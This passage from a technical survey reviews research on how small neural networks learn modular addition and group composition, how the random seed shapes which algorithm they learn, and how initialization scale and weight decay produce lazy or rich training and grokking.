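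The researchers downloaded the two models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the clock model, they examined the units of frequency 21 and found a disc, with more than 99% of the variation in two directions. The pizza model looked almost identical. Differences in training between the two studies cannot explain this result, which makes it the most direct evidence against the clock account, though it concerns one frequency in one network. These units in the clock model were most active when a and b were close together, yet Zhong and colleagues had found that the model's correct logits did not depend on a − b. The new study does not trace how the network gets from these activations to those logits.

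For a larger sample, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained four kinds of network with p = 59. Two were transformers, one with constant attention and one with learned attention. The other two had no attention and either added or concatenated the two embeddings. For each unit, the researchers recorded the centre of mass of its activity and the pair (a, b) that activated it most, which has a = b when the phases are equal. They compared the networks' distributions of each measurement using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions.

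The distance between the two attention types was 0.0237 for the maximum and 0.0181 for the centre of mass, though an appendix gives 0.0338 and 0.0210. With either set of figures, the two types are much closer to each other than to the concatenating networks, which lie 0.17 to 0.21 away. The paper is also inconsistent about sample size. The main text describes 703 networks drawn from the four designs, while two appendices give 703 for each design, which would total 2,812. The sample is large in either case, because each network contributes many units.

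Networks with up to three layers gave similar results. The researchers compared them using Betti numbers, which count the separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows of a shape. A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). Across 100 seeds for each model, the first layer mostly formed a disc in models with either type of attention and in those with added embeddings, but a torus in those with concatenated embeddings. Later layers formed discs or circles. The method can miss a small hole and mistake a ring for a disc, as the researchers found when they checked some of the discs in the logits by hand. It also ignores distances, so it cannot show whether one disc is slightly thicker than another.

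### What attention still changes

These results show that learned attention does not usually replace the disc with a different shape, though it may still make some difference. The study compared only the two ends of the attention scale and did not repeat the width sweep. The models with learned attention also had three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay, which could partly account for any difference or similarity.

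The attention types overlap on the two order parameters from 2023, but they differ more on these than in their phases. The distance between them is 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, where learned attention and concatenation are 1.24 apart. The paper describes the attention types as very close, but its table labels the 0.775 distance a "very strong difference". Networks with learned attention ranged widely on both measures, which fits a continuum better than two separate groups.

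Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two order parameters actually detect whether φ and ψ differ, which depends largely on how the network combines its inputs. If it adds the embeddings first, every unit applies the same weights to both, so the phases must be equal. The constant-attention transformer comes close to this, but its phases can differ slightly because a skip connection, a path around the attention layer, carries the second embedding forward once more. With learned attention, the phases spread slightly further. Concatenation gives each unit separate weights for a and b, so the phases can differ freely, and in practice they vary widely. The concatenating networks look like clocks on both order parameters, although they have no attention with which to multiply the embeddings.

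The argument for a single algorithm is that all four designs compute the same map from torus to circle, which takes two angles to their sum. But this map is just modular addition written in terms of angles, so any accurate network that represents its inputs and outputs as circles must approximate it. An algorithm also includes the intermediate steps, so computing the same map is not enough to show that the designs use the same algorithm.

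At a coarse level, clock and pizza belong to one class of algorithm, which represents numbers as waves of several frequencies and adds up the resulting scores. This description is enough to explain why several frequencies work better than one. At a finer level, the networks differ in how nearly equal their phases are, and this affects their behaviour. With a single circle, a torus can separate opposite pairs but a disc cannot. Whether the inputs are added or concatenated has a large and clear effect at this level. The attention rate has a smaller effect, and the 2023 map may show gradual movement within one class instead of a boundary between two algorithms.

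## Which group representations a network learns

The numbers modulo p form a group under addition. A group is a set of elements with an associative rule that combines any two into a third, where one element changes nothing and every element has an inverse that undoes it. When p is prime, all nonzero frequencies in modular addition are equivalent, because renumbering the elements turns any one into any other. Other groups have counterparts to these frequencies that differ in size and usefulness, so researchers can test whether networks learn some more often than others.

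### Permutations as matrices

The six ways to rearrange three objects form a group. One leaves everything in place, three swap two objects, and two move all three objects in a cycle. The product ab means doing b first and then a. The order matters, since doing two different swaps in one order gives one of the cycles, and reversing the order gives the other. In the composition task, a network receives a and b as arbitrary symbols and must output the symbol for ab. The full table for this group has 36 entries.

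A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

If the three objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, every permutation of them is a rotation or reflection of the plane. The 2 × 2 matrices that describe these movements form the standard representation. The sign representation assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to those made of an odd number. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every permutation. These three representations are irreducible, meaning they cannot be split into smaller blocks, and every other representation of the group is a combination of them.

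The character χ(g) is the trace of ρ(g), the sum of the entries on its diagonal. It is largest for the element that changes nothing. If c is a candidate answer and c⁻¹ undoes c, then abc⁻¹ changes nothing exactly when c = ab, so χ(abc⁻¹) can be used to score c. Under the standard representation, the right answer scores 2, the three candidates that differ from it by a swap score 0, and the other two score −1. Under the sign representation, the right answer and two wrong ones all score 1, so the score cannot identify the right answer.

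With n objects, the standard representation has dimension n − 1, and its character is the number of objects left in place, minus 1.

### An algorithm built from representations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks compose elements of any finite group in three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which equals χ(abc⁻¹).

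A network can do this with several representations at once and add the scores. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2 cos w(a+b−c), which is twice the clock formula. Each frequency w therefore corresponds to one irreducible representation.

The third step needs only fixed weights, but the second needs multiplication. For the sign representation, they traced it completely. If s and t are the signs of a and b, then

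|s + t| − |s − t| = 2st

and four ReLU units can supply the two absolute values. They did not work out how the units multiply larger matrices.

The main network had one inner layer of 128 units and was trained on 40% of the table for the 120 permutations of five objects. It learned the sign representation with 7 units and the 4-dimensional standard representation with 119, leaving two units inactive. The characters of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that part cut the loss on unseen pairs by 70%. The entries of ρ(ab) accounted for 11.3% of the variance in the standard units, but removing them raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, worse than guessing. Removing the parts that depended on a alone or b alone did not change the loss.

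Chughtai and colleagues trained fully connected networks and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each. The groups were addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the permutations of five and of six objects, and the even permutations of five. For every group, a few representations accounted on average for at least 93% of the variance in the embeddings and output weights.

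The representations a network learned were much less predictable. In 50 runs that differed only in the random seed, networks trained on permutations of five objects most often learned the sign and standard representations. They learned the two 5-dimensional representations and the second 4-dimensional one (the standard representation multiplied by the sign) less often, at about the same rate as each other. No network learned the 6-dimensional representation. Most networks learned two representations, but some learned more.

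The paper describes this as evidence for weak universality, the idea that all networks trained on a task use the same class of algorithm but differ in how they carry it out. It also describes this as evidence against strong universality, which holds that similar training also produces the same features and circuits, in this case the same representations.

The researchers had expected networks to favour low-dimensional representations, but found only a loose trend. Dimension cannot explain why networks favoured the standard representation over its sign-multiplied version, since both have dimension 4. The sign-multiplied version also separates right from wrong answers more clearly. Both versions score the right answer 4, but the nearest wrong answers score 2 under the standard representation and 1 under the sign-multiplied version. The sign representation partly makes up for the standard representation's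 weakness, because the wrong answers that score 2 are those one swap away from the right one, which have the opposite sign.

### Coset circuits

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network on permutations of five and six objects and rejected this account. They argue that the units detect cosets. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as the permutations that leave place 5 alone. Combining all its members with one fixed permutation gives a coset, such as the permutations that move the object in place 5 to place 1.

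A unit can detect that coset by adding two numbers, one that depends only on a and one that depends only on b. The permutation b moves the object in place 5 to some place k, and the product ab brings it to place 1 only if a moves the object in place k to place 1. The first number encodes the place from which a moves an object to place 1 (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for places 1 to 5). The second encodes the place to which b moves the object in place 5 (−4, −2, 0, 2 or 4). The sum is zero exactly when the two places match. A ReLU unit is active only when the sum is positive, so a second unit with reversed signs has to cover the negative sums. The 25 combinations of starting and final place together identify the permutation, and the output layer uses the active units to rule out candidates.

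We cannot tell from the logits which of the two accounts is correct, because a candidate that agrees with ab in more places avoids more of these eliminations, and the number of places where they agree, minus 1, equals the standard character.

Stander and colleagues therefore examined 128 networks trained on five objects and 100 trained on six. For each unit, they searched all subgroups for the one whose cosets left the least variation in the unit's input. In over 99.2% of units, the input varied less within cosets than overall, and in most of those it barely varied within cosets at all. Apart from the sign representation, they found no stored matrices and no matrix multiplication. They also found that circuits for the same subgroup used different representations in different runs, which would count as two separate circuits under the earlier account.

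Their interventions are less decisive. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the average loss from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, as expected if pairs of units work as switches for coset membership. But |x| equals 2·ReLU(x) − x, and in these networks x is the sum of a term that depends on a and a term that depends on b. If those terms cancel in the output, the replacement doubles the logits, which roughly squares a small loss. The earlier account also predicts this drop in loss, since removing those terms had changed nothing in the main network of 2023.

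### One description for both

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both studies had missed. The matrices of the standard representation for three objects move the corners of the triangle onto each other. Wu and colleagues call any set of vectors that a representation ρ permutes in this way a ρ-set. In their account, each unit belongs to a pair of vectors u and v from such a set, and all the units in a circuit share one further vector q:

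input = u·ρ(a)q − q·ρ(b)v

output weight for c = −u·ρ(c)v

These weights are combinations of entries from one representation's matrices, as the 2023 study found. They are also constant on cosets, because u·ρ(a)q depends only on which corner a moves to u. Wu and colleagues prove that any function with both properties has this form.

Adding up the units for all pairs and relabelling the corners gives

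score(c) = −Σ [u·ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)v] · ReLU(q·u − q·v)

For the right answer, a⁻¹cb⁻¹ leaves every corner in place, so the bracket is u·v. With corners at distance 1 from the centre, u·v is 1 when the corners are the same and −½ when they differ. The ReLU factor removes the pairs with u = v, so every remaining bracket is −½, the lowest possible value, and the score is at its maximum. If q has a different product with each corner, a wrong answer moves at least one corner v to a corner u with a larger q·u. The bracket for that pair is 1, which lowers the score. The ReLU units compare numbers, and no separate step multiplies two matrices.

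Wu and colleagues tested their account by writing a program that uses the proposed structure to prove a minimum accuracy for a given network without trying every input. For 45 of 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, and it ran about three times faster than an exhaustive check. A similar program based on cosets alone could not guarantee any accuracy for any network. That does not refute the coset account, since a proof may fail because its assumptions are too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues' program also gave a guarantee of zero for about half the networks. In many of these, q varied between units or some pairs of corners were missing, although all 100 networks had both of the properties reported earlier. The combined account is therefore well supported for about half the networks and incomplete for the rest.

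### What theory says about the choice

Two papers from 2026 derive representations from the training process itself. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, study networks that compose k elements at once, in the limit where the initial weights shrink to zero. In this limit, units stay near zero for a long time and then suddenly grow. The units still near zero turn towards whatever would most reduce the remaining error. The paper proves that this is the representation, among those not yet learned, with the largest value of

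‖x̂(ρ)‖^(k+1) / (C·n)^((k−1)/2)

Here n is the dimension of ρ, and C is 1 if ρ can be written with real matrices and 2 if it needs complex ones. The norm ‖x̂(ρ)‖ measures how strongly ρ is present in the vectors that encode the group elements, so an experimenter can change the order in which the network learns representations by changing the encoding.

If each element has its own arbitrary symbol, all non-trivial representations are equally strong in the encoding, and the network learns those with low dimensions first. With two inputs, a real representation of dimension 1 scores √2 times as much as one of dimension 2, but with five inputs it scores 4 times as much. The researchers tested this on the symmetries of a triangle, the same group as the permutations of three objects. The delay between learning the sign representation and the 2-dimensional one grew with the number of inputs. However,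 they also changed the scale of the initial weights whenever they changed the number of inputs, so the number of inputs may not be the only cause of the longer delay.

Marchetti and colleagues call this a form of strong universality, but it concerns the order in which networks learn representations. It does not imply that every network ends up with the same few. Their networks have to reproduce the whole encoding of the answer, so a wide enough network eventually learns every representation in that encoding. The proof assumes that each unit keeps its representation once it has grown, which held approximately in experiments with small initial weights.

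Width determines whether a network can learn the task exactly. For two inputs, a width of 12 times the sum of n³ over the non-trivial representations is enough, where n is each representation's dimension and all the representations are real. That comes to 7,140 units for permutations of five objects. In a network with one hidden layer, the necessary width grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Deeper networks can avoid this by composing the elements in pairs. However, the paper proves only that suitable weights exist and does not show that depth changes which representations training selects.

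*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that, with probability 1, each individual unit converges to a single non-trivial representation (together with its complex conjugate, if different). The unit's weights take the form u·ρ(g)q, as in Wu and colleagues' formula, except that u need not belong to a ρ-set. The proof covers two-input networks with squaring units, trained on the whole table. It keeps the length of each unit's weight vectors fixed and uses an approximation of the loss that is accurate while the logits are small.

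The representation a unit converges to depends on its random starting weights. A representation of dimension n has n² matrix entries, so it starts with a share of those weights proportional to n². In experiments on permutations of four objects, more units converged to higher-dimensional representations than to lower-dimensional ones, even though the lower-dimensional ones can reduce the loss further. The paper's proof that units are distributed evenly across representations covers only groups in which order does not matter, such as modular addition, and only when no non-trivial representation is its own conjugate. The paper leaves the distribution for other groups open.

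### Comparison with the 2023 networks

Wu and colleagues offer a third explanation, based on the number of units a circuit needs. A complete circuit has one unit for every ordered pair of vectors in its ρ-set. The smallest such set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for its sign-multiplied version, so the circuits need 25 and 100 units. Extending the count to the other representations of the permutations of five objects allows a comparison of all three explanations:

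| Representation | How often networks learned it in 2023 | Units in the smallest complete circuit | Priority with tiny initial weights | Share of random initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign (dimension 1) | most often | 2 to 4 | 1.00 | 1% |
| Standard (4) | most often | 25 | 0.50 | 13% |
| Standard × sign (4) | less often | 100 | 0.50 | 13% |
| Two others (5) | less often | 36 and 100 | 0.45 | 21% each |
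| Last (6) | never | 400 | 0.41 | 30% |

The priority from "Sequential Group Composition" correctly puts the sign representation first, but it gives the two 4-dimensional representations the same value, so it cannot explain why networks learned one more often than the other. Ranking representations by their share of the initial weights would favour the 6-dimensional one, which no network learned. However, that share concerns how many units a representation ends up with, while the 2023 survey counted how many networks used it at all. The sign representation, for example, appeared in most networks but took up only 7 of the 128 units in the main one.

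Neither theory predicts the observed frequencies or covers the conditions of 2023, when networks with ReLU units were trained with strong weight decay on less than half of the table.

The number of units a representation needs best matches how often networks learned it. This number distinguishes the two 4-dimensional representations, and the circuit for the 6-dimensional representation would not fit into a layer of 128 units. But Wu and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the frequencies, and it matches the order of the frequencies better than their proportions. One of the 5-dimensional representations needs only 36 units, yet networks learned it about as often as the representations that need 100.

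If the number of units matters, a network's width should affect which representations it learns. Chughtai and colleagues repeated the experiment with 32 to 256 units and noticed no such effect, although they give no counts and many of the small networks failed to generalize. Some small networks did drop the sign representation late in training and learn a higher-dimensional one instead, possibly because they had too few units for both. Even 256 units are too few for a complete 6-dimensional circuit, so a range of widths that extended past 400 units would be a stronger test.

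Architecture also matters, at least for the number of representations a network learns. Transformers consistently learned fewer than fully connected networks did, despite having more parameters. The two designs differed in several ways, including the width of the inner layer, so the comparison does not show which difference was responsible.

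## What the random seed decides

Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on permutations of five objects, changing only the random seed. The networks learned the same class of algorithm but did not all learn the same representations. A seed can also change the class, so that one network counts parentheses while another checks their nesting, or it can change only when an algorithm appears. A change of class is the most serious problem for anyone looking for regularities, because it means that the chosen training conditions do not determine which algorithm a network learns.

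### Which frequency a unit learns

The work on margins explains why each unit in a network trained on modular addition settles on one frequency, but not which one. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces that frequency to the unit's initial weights.

Their network has one inner layer and no learned embedding. Each unit has a list of p input weights, which it applies to both numbers, and a list of p output weights, one for each candidate answer. Any such list is a constant plus a sum of waves, so a unit with random weights starts with a little of every frequency. For a given frequency, let α be the height of the wave in the input weights and β its height in the output weights, and let φ and χ be the phases of the two waves. In a trained unit, the output phase is twice the input phase. The misalignment is the distance from that state,

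D = 2φ − χ

measured the shorter way round the circle, so it lies between 0° and 180°. While the weights are small, training changes these quantities approximately as follows:

dα/dt = 2p · αβ · cos D

dβ/dt = p · α² · cos D

dD/dt = −p · (4β + α²/β) · sin D

(The paper's main text has a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its proofs have the plus.) Both waves grow when D is below 90° and shrink when it is above. D falls towards zero, and both this alignment and the growth are faster when the waves are larger. No equation involves any other frequency or unit, so at this stage no frequency holds back another, although the paper calls this a competition.

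He and colleagues prove that if all the frequencies in a unit start at the same height with independent random phases, the frequency with the smallest initial misalignment stays ahead and, with high probability, soon far exceeds the others in height. The proof assumes squaring units, training on the full addition table, infinitely small training steps, and initial weights so small that the network still gives every answer nearly the same probability.

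As an illustration, suppose that three frequencies start at the same height with misalignments of 10°, 40° and 80°. Solving the equations shows how many times their output waves have grown by the time the leader has grown tenfold and a hundredfold:

| Initial misalignment | Growth when the leader reaches 10 | Growth when the leader reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 10 | 100 |
| 40° | 7.1 | 19 |
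| 80° | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The frequencies stay close in size at first, and the one with the smallest initial misalignment pulls away late. How far ahead it gets depends on the initial gap between the two smallest misalignments. With p = 23 there are 11 frequencies, and the two smallest misalignments average 15° and 30°. Starting from those values, the second frequency grows about 55-fold before the first leaves it behind for good. With p = 113 the averages are about 3° and 6°, and the second frequency grows more than a thousandfold. Since the equations hold only while the weights are small, the initial weights must be much smaller at large p for one frequency to clearly dominate.

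Under ordinary initialization, the waves start at different heights, and a taller wave can win even if it is more misaligned. In the experiments with p = 23 and 512 units, every frequency won in some units, so the network as a whole used all of them, and the seed determined which unit got which frequency.

In networks with learned embeddings, only a few frequencies survive, so the seed affects the whole network. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied networks in which three to five of the 29 frequencies for p = 59 typically survived. They took ten initial embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, redrawing the other weights and the training data every time. A frequency's initial strength in the embedding had a correlation of 0.85 with how often it survived. When they artificially made one frequency much stronger than the rest, it survived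 almost every time, which shows that initial strength helps cause survival. They also report a classifier that identified survivors with 83.8% accuracy from initial strength and early growth, but because most frequencies die out, predicting that none survive would be about as accurate unless the sample was balanced.

The frequency can therefore be partly predicted from the initial weights. The prediction is nearly certain for the idealized unit but only probabilistic for an ordinary network.

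### Which algorithm a network learns

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, gave an early demonstration that seeds can change more than details. They trained 100 copies of the pretrained language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test.

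The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs that separate grammatical understanding from the shortcut of answering yes whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best copy was far from mastering the grammatical rule. A wide range of scores need not mean there are two distinct groups, but *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work which found that the more successful copies and the failing ones lie in separate basins of the loss landscape.

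It takes many training runs to see how scores are distributed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the scores had two peaks, one for networks that failed on the longer sums and one for networks that succeeded. The peaks remained when they replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of error. Successful runs first appeared abruptly, at three layers in one series and at two attention heads in another. As size increased further, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common score jumped.

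Zhao and colleagues did not trace the algorithms behind the two peaks, so the addition results show only that some networks succeeded and others failed. Their grammar task comes closer to identifying two distinct methods. Networks had to turn statements into questions, and the training questions could be formed by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main auxiliary verb. In one set of 80 six-layer networks, most scored 100% on questions where the two rules give different answers, and some scored 0%, as they would if they consistently followed the other rule.

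Full pretraining runs seem to vary less across seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared fifty language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, except in two runs at the largest size that also had sudden spikes in training loss. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), however, five of eight seeds reached similar quality with an ordinary training recipe, and three clearly did not.

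The models in "PolyPythias" had similar accuracy but agreed only moderately on individual questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Van der Wal and colleagues measured performance, internal representations and weight statistics, but did not test whether the models had learned different algorithms.

### When an algorithm appears

Seeds usually affect the timing of grokking less than training conditions do. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) measured how long networks took to grok modular addition and division, and repeated ten of the settings with five seeds each. The standard deviation across seeds was 8% of the mean time at the median setting, and 18% at a setting near the boundary where networks stop grokking reliably. Across all settings, the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing ranged from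 100 steps to more than 100,000.

Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with about 12,000 parameters on addition modulo 10, using ten random seeds. Depending on the seed, accuracy on unseen sums began to rise sharply after between about 320 and 760 passes through the data.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) examines attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Batch size and context length largely determined when these heads formed, and the timing varied little across three seeds at each of six settings. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) forecasts the remaining variation in timing between seeds, with the settings held fixed.

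"PolyPythias" measures when the statistics of the weights change, which can happen without the model learning a new algorithm. In the models with 160 million parameters, the last such change came at step 100,000, give or take 1,600. In those with 410 million parameters, the first change came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps even after excluding the two unstable seeds.

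Networks that differ only in when they generalize can appear to have learned different algorithms. If experimenters stop training too early, they will misclassify a network that would have generalized later as a memorizer. Kataria notes that near the boundary, chance can decide whether a network groks within the 150,000 steps allowed. The problem is worse when learning times have a long tail, as they do on some Markov-chain tasks.

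### How many seeds a boundary needs

An average over seeds can mislead, however many seeds it includes, because it hides how the scores are spread. In the grammar experiments of Zhao and colleagues, scores for three-layer networks clustered around 70%, while scores for six-layer networks split towards the extremes. Seven perfect scores and three zeros would also average 70%. Plotting a single run at each model size can mislead too, because on their addition task some seeds produced a smooth curve and others a sudden jump.

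Once the runs are sorted by algorithm, estimating the share q that learned one of them is like estimating the bias of a coin. With n seeds, the 95% margin of error is roughly 2√(q(1 − q)/n). At a boundary, where q is about one half, this gives:

| Seeds at one setting | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 32 points |
| 15 | 26 points |
| 100 | 10 points |
| 400 | 5 points |

Li and colleagues had 15 networks at each setting in the parentheses experiment, enough to detect a large shift in the share of networks that learn a given algorithm but not a small one. Distinguishing a 30% share from a 50% share takes about 90 seeds at each setting.

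Unanimous results from a few seeds are also weaker evidence than they seem. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) points out that ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%. If one run in ten learns a rival algorithm, an experiment with ten seeds will miss it about a third of the time, and it takes 29 seeds to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In one setting of Ootani's pilot experiments, all three seeds failed to generalize, but with ten seeds, three succeeded.

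Experimenters can locate a boundary without running 100 seeds at every setting. They can run one seed at each of many settings and fit a curve for q, much as Zhong and colleagues did for attention rate and width. Repeated seeds matter most near the boundary, where outcomes are most mixed.

### Predicting proportions

A law that predicts the proportions of each class should give mixed outcomes at a boundary and nearly uniform ones far from it.

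One of Ootani's experiments supports the idea that the proportion of runs that generalize can be stable even when individual outcomes are not. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Ootani changed only this order, by training on four processor threads instead of one, and compared 300 pairs of runs with the same seeds. In 49 pairs, one run generalized and the other did not, but the number of runs that generalized changed only from 74 to 81.

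If the change had redrawn every outcome at random, about 115 pairs would have differed, so the seed still carried information about the result. But the initial weights and the order of the data were not enough to determine it. Predicting a network's class can therefore be harder than predicting which frequency dominates in an idealized unit.

In some experiments, the variation between seeds also narrows as expected. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, an openly available language model, gave its final attention layer and output layer new random weights, and continued training on mixtures of news and multiple-choice exam questions, with 80 seeds per mixture. In the version with 0.5 billion parameters, most runs scored near zero when exam questions made up 5% of the data, because they failed to answer in the right format. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored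 around or above the 25% expected from guessing. The version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level at 10%. In a separate counting task, the group of failing networks disappeared at the largest widths and depths.

The grammar task did not follow this pattern. Zhao and colleagues raised the share of sentences that favour the main-verb rule to 100%, and some networks still learned to move the first verb. Increasing the depth from three layers to six split the scores into two peaks instead of bringing them together. The researchers suggest that their sentences may have lacked variety, in which case even the most favourable data may still have been close to the boundary. Alternatively, the two rules may coexist over a wide range of conditions, and a law would then have to predict both the width and the position of that range.

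## Initialization scale and weight decay

The initialization scale determines the overall size of a network's initial weights, whose pattern is determined by the seed. Two networks that start with the same pattern at different sizes can fit the training data equally well and still learn different solutions. For some simple models, a formula gives the solution at every starting size. Weight decay shrinks the weights during training, so it can gradually undo the effect of a large initialization.

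### Lazy and rich training

As long as the weights w stay close to their initial values w₀, a network's output is approximately

f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀) · (w − w₀)

where ∇f(w₀) lists how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. These responses differ from input to input, so they act as features of the input. If the approximation holds throughout training, the features stay fixed and the network only learns how much to use each one, as a linear model does. This is the lazy regime. Many papers call it the kernel regime, after the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are according to these features. In the rich regime, the features themselves change to fit the task.

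Large initial weights keep a network lazy because tiny relative changes in them are enough to fit the data. In a model whose output is a² − b², with both weights starting at 10, raising the output from 0 to 0.8 only requires moving a to 10.02 and b to 9.98. The derivative of the output with respect to a, which is 2a, hardly changes. If both weights start at 0.01, a has to grow about ninetyfold, and the derivative grows by the same factor. More generally, multiplying all the weights of a D-layer ReLU network without biases by c multiplies its output by c^D, so the relative change in the weights needed for a given change in the output shrinks as 1/c^D.

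*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) lists three other ways to make a network lazy: widening it, multiplying its output by a large constant, and shrinking the target values. Starting one layer much larger than the other also pushes a simple two-layer model towards the lazy regime, according to *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021).

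### One equation with many solutions

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, derived exactly which solution a simple model finds. Suppose that the training data amount to one equation, 2u + v = 2, which has infinitely many solutions. The model represents the unknowns as

u = a² − b², v = c² − d²

and all four weights start at the same value α. Gradient descent with very small steps changes each weight at a rate proportional to its current size, and twice as fast for a and b as for c and d, because u has the coefficient 2. Solving these equations gives

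u = 2α² sinh(2z), v = 2α² sinh(z)

where z rises from 0 until 2u + v = 2. The function sinh(z) is close to z when z is small and grows exponentially when z is large. The solutions are:

| Starting size α | u | v | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 1.200 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 | 0.800 | 1.197 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 | 0.915 | 1.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 1.005 |

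When the initial weights are large, z stays small and u is twice v, which gives the solution with the smallest sum of squares, (u, v) = (0.8, 0.4). When the initial weights are small, they have to grow to many times their original size, and a and b, which grow faster, become much larger than c and d. The result then approaches (1, 0), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values.

Woodworth and colleagues prove a general version for any number of unknowns βᵢ and equations, provided that training reaches zero error. The model finds the solution that minimizes

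Q = α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(x) = 2 − √(4 + x²) + x · arcsinh(x/2)

For small x, q(x) is close to x²/4, which gives the sum of squares. For large x, it grows roughly like |x| ln |x|, which in the limit gives the sum of absolute values. Q changes smoothly with α, so the transition between the two solutions is gradual.

The difference matters most when only a few of many inputs are relevant, because minimizing the sum of absolute values tends to set the weights on irrelevant inputs to zero. If r of d inputs are relevant, the number of examples needed grows like r log d for a model in the rich limit and like d for a lazy model.

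Reaching the rich limit can require an extremely small initialization. If the equation were 2u + 1.9v = 2, the two growth rates would be nearly equal and v would shrink only as α^0.1, so reducing v to 0.01 would require an α of about 10⁻²⁰. Woodworth and colleagues find that models with three or more layers need much less extreme values of α. In their experiments with deeper nonlinear networks, standard initializations were close to the edge of the lazy regime, so moderate changes in scale may matter in practice.

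### Weight decay and delayed generalization

Adding weight decay of strength λ to the same model makes it grok. Without decay, training never changes the products ab and cd. With decay, these products shrink as e^(−2λt), and at time t the model has nearly the solution it would have reached from a start of

α e^(−λt)

With α = 10 and λ = 0.001, the model quickly finds (0.8, 0.4), then reaches the other three rows of the table in order, at times of about 2,300, 4,600 and 6,900. If the true rule involves only u, the error on new data stays high long after the model has fitted its training data, and then falls. The effective starting size reaches 1 after a time of (ln α)/λ.

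Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, prove that a broad class of networks changes implicit bias on the same timescale. An implicit bias is a tendency of training to find one solution over others that fit equally well. When the initialization scale α is large and the weight decay λ is weak, the network behaves like a lazy model until just before time (ln α)/λ. Just after that time, it approaches a solution with small weights or, in classification, a large margin. The transition is sharp in the strict sense that its share of the training time goes to zero as α grows. The theorem covers only smooth networks, which excludes ReLU networks. It also guarantees only that the late solution satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, so a better solution may exist.

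Lyu and colleagues delayed generalization in ReLU networks trained on addition modulo 97 by enlarging the initial weights or weakening the weight decay. They also trained a model to fill in a multiplication table from 5% of its entries. The model fitted those entries in about 10 steps but took about a million to fill in the rest. With their settings, (ln α)/λ corresponds to about 230,000 steps, which is roughly the right order of magnitude.

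The late solution can also be worse than the early one. In another experiment, Lyu and colleagues generated data that suited the early bias. The network reached 100% accuracy on new data and later fell to nearly 50%, which is chance level. They call this "misgrokking". Weight decay therefore helps only when the solution with small weights matches the task, and the way a model represents its solution affects which solution has small weights. In the model above, small weights mean a small sum of the absolute values of u and v, and decay leads to (1, 0). In an ordinary linear model, where u and v are themselves the weights, decay leads to (0.8, 0.4).

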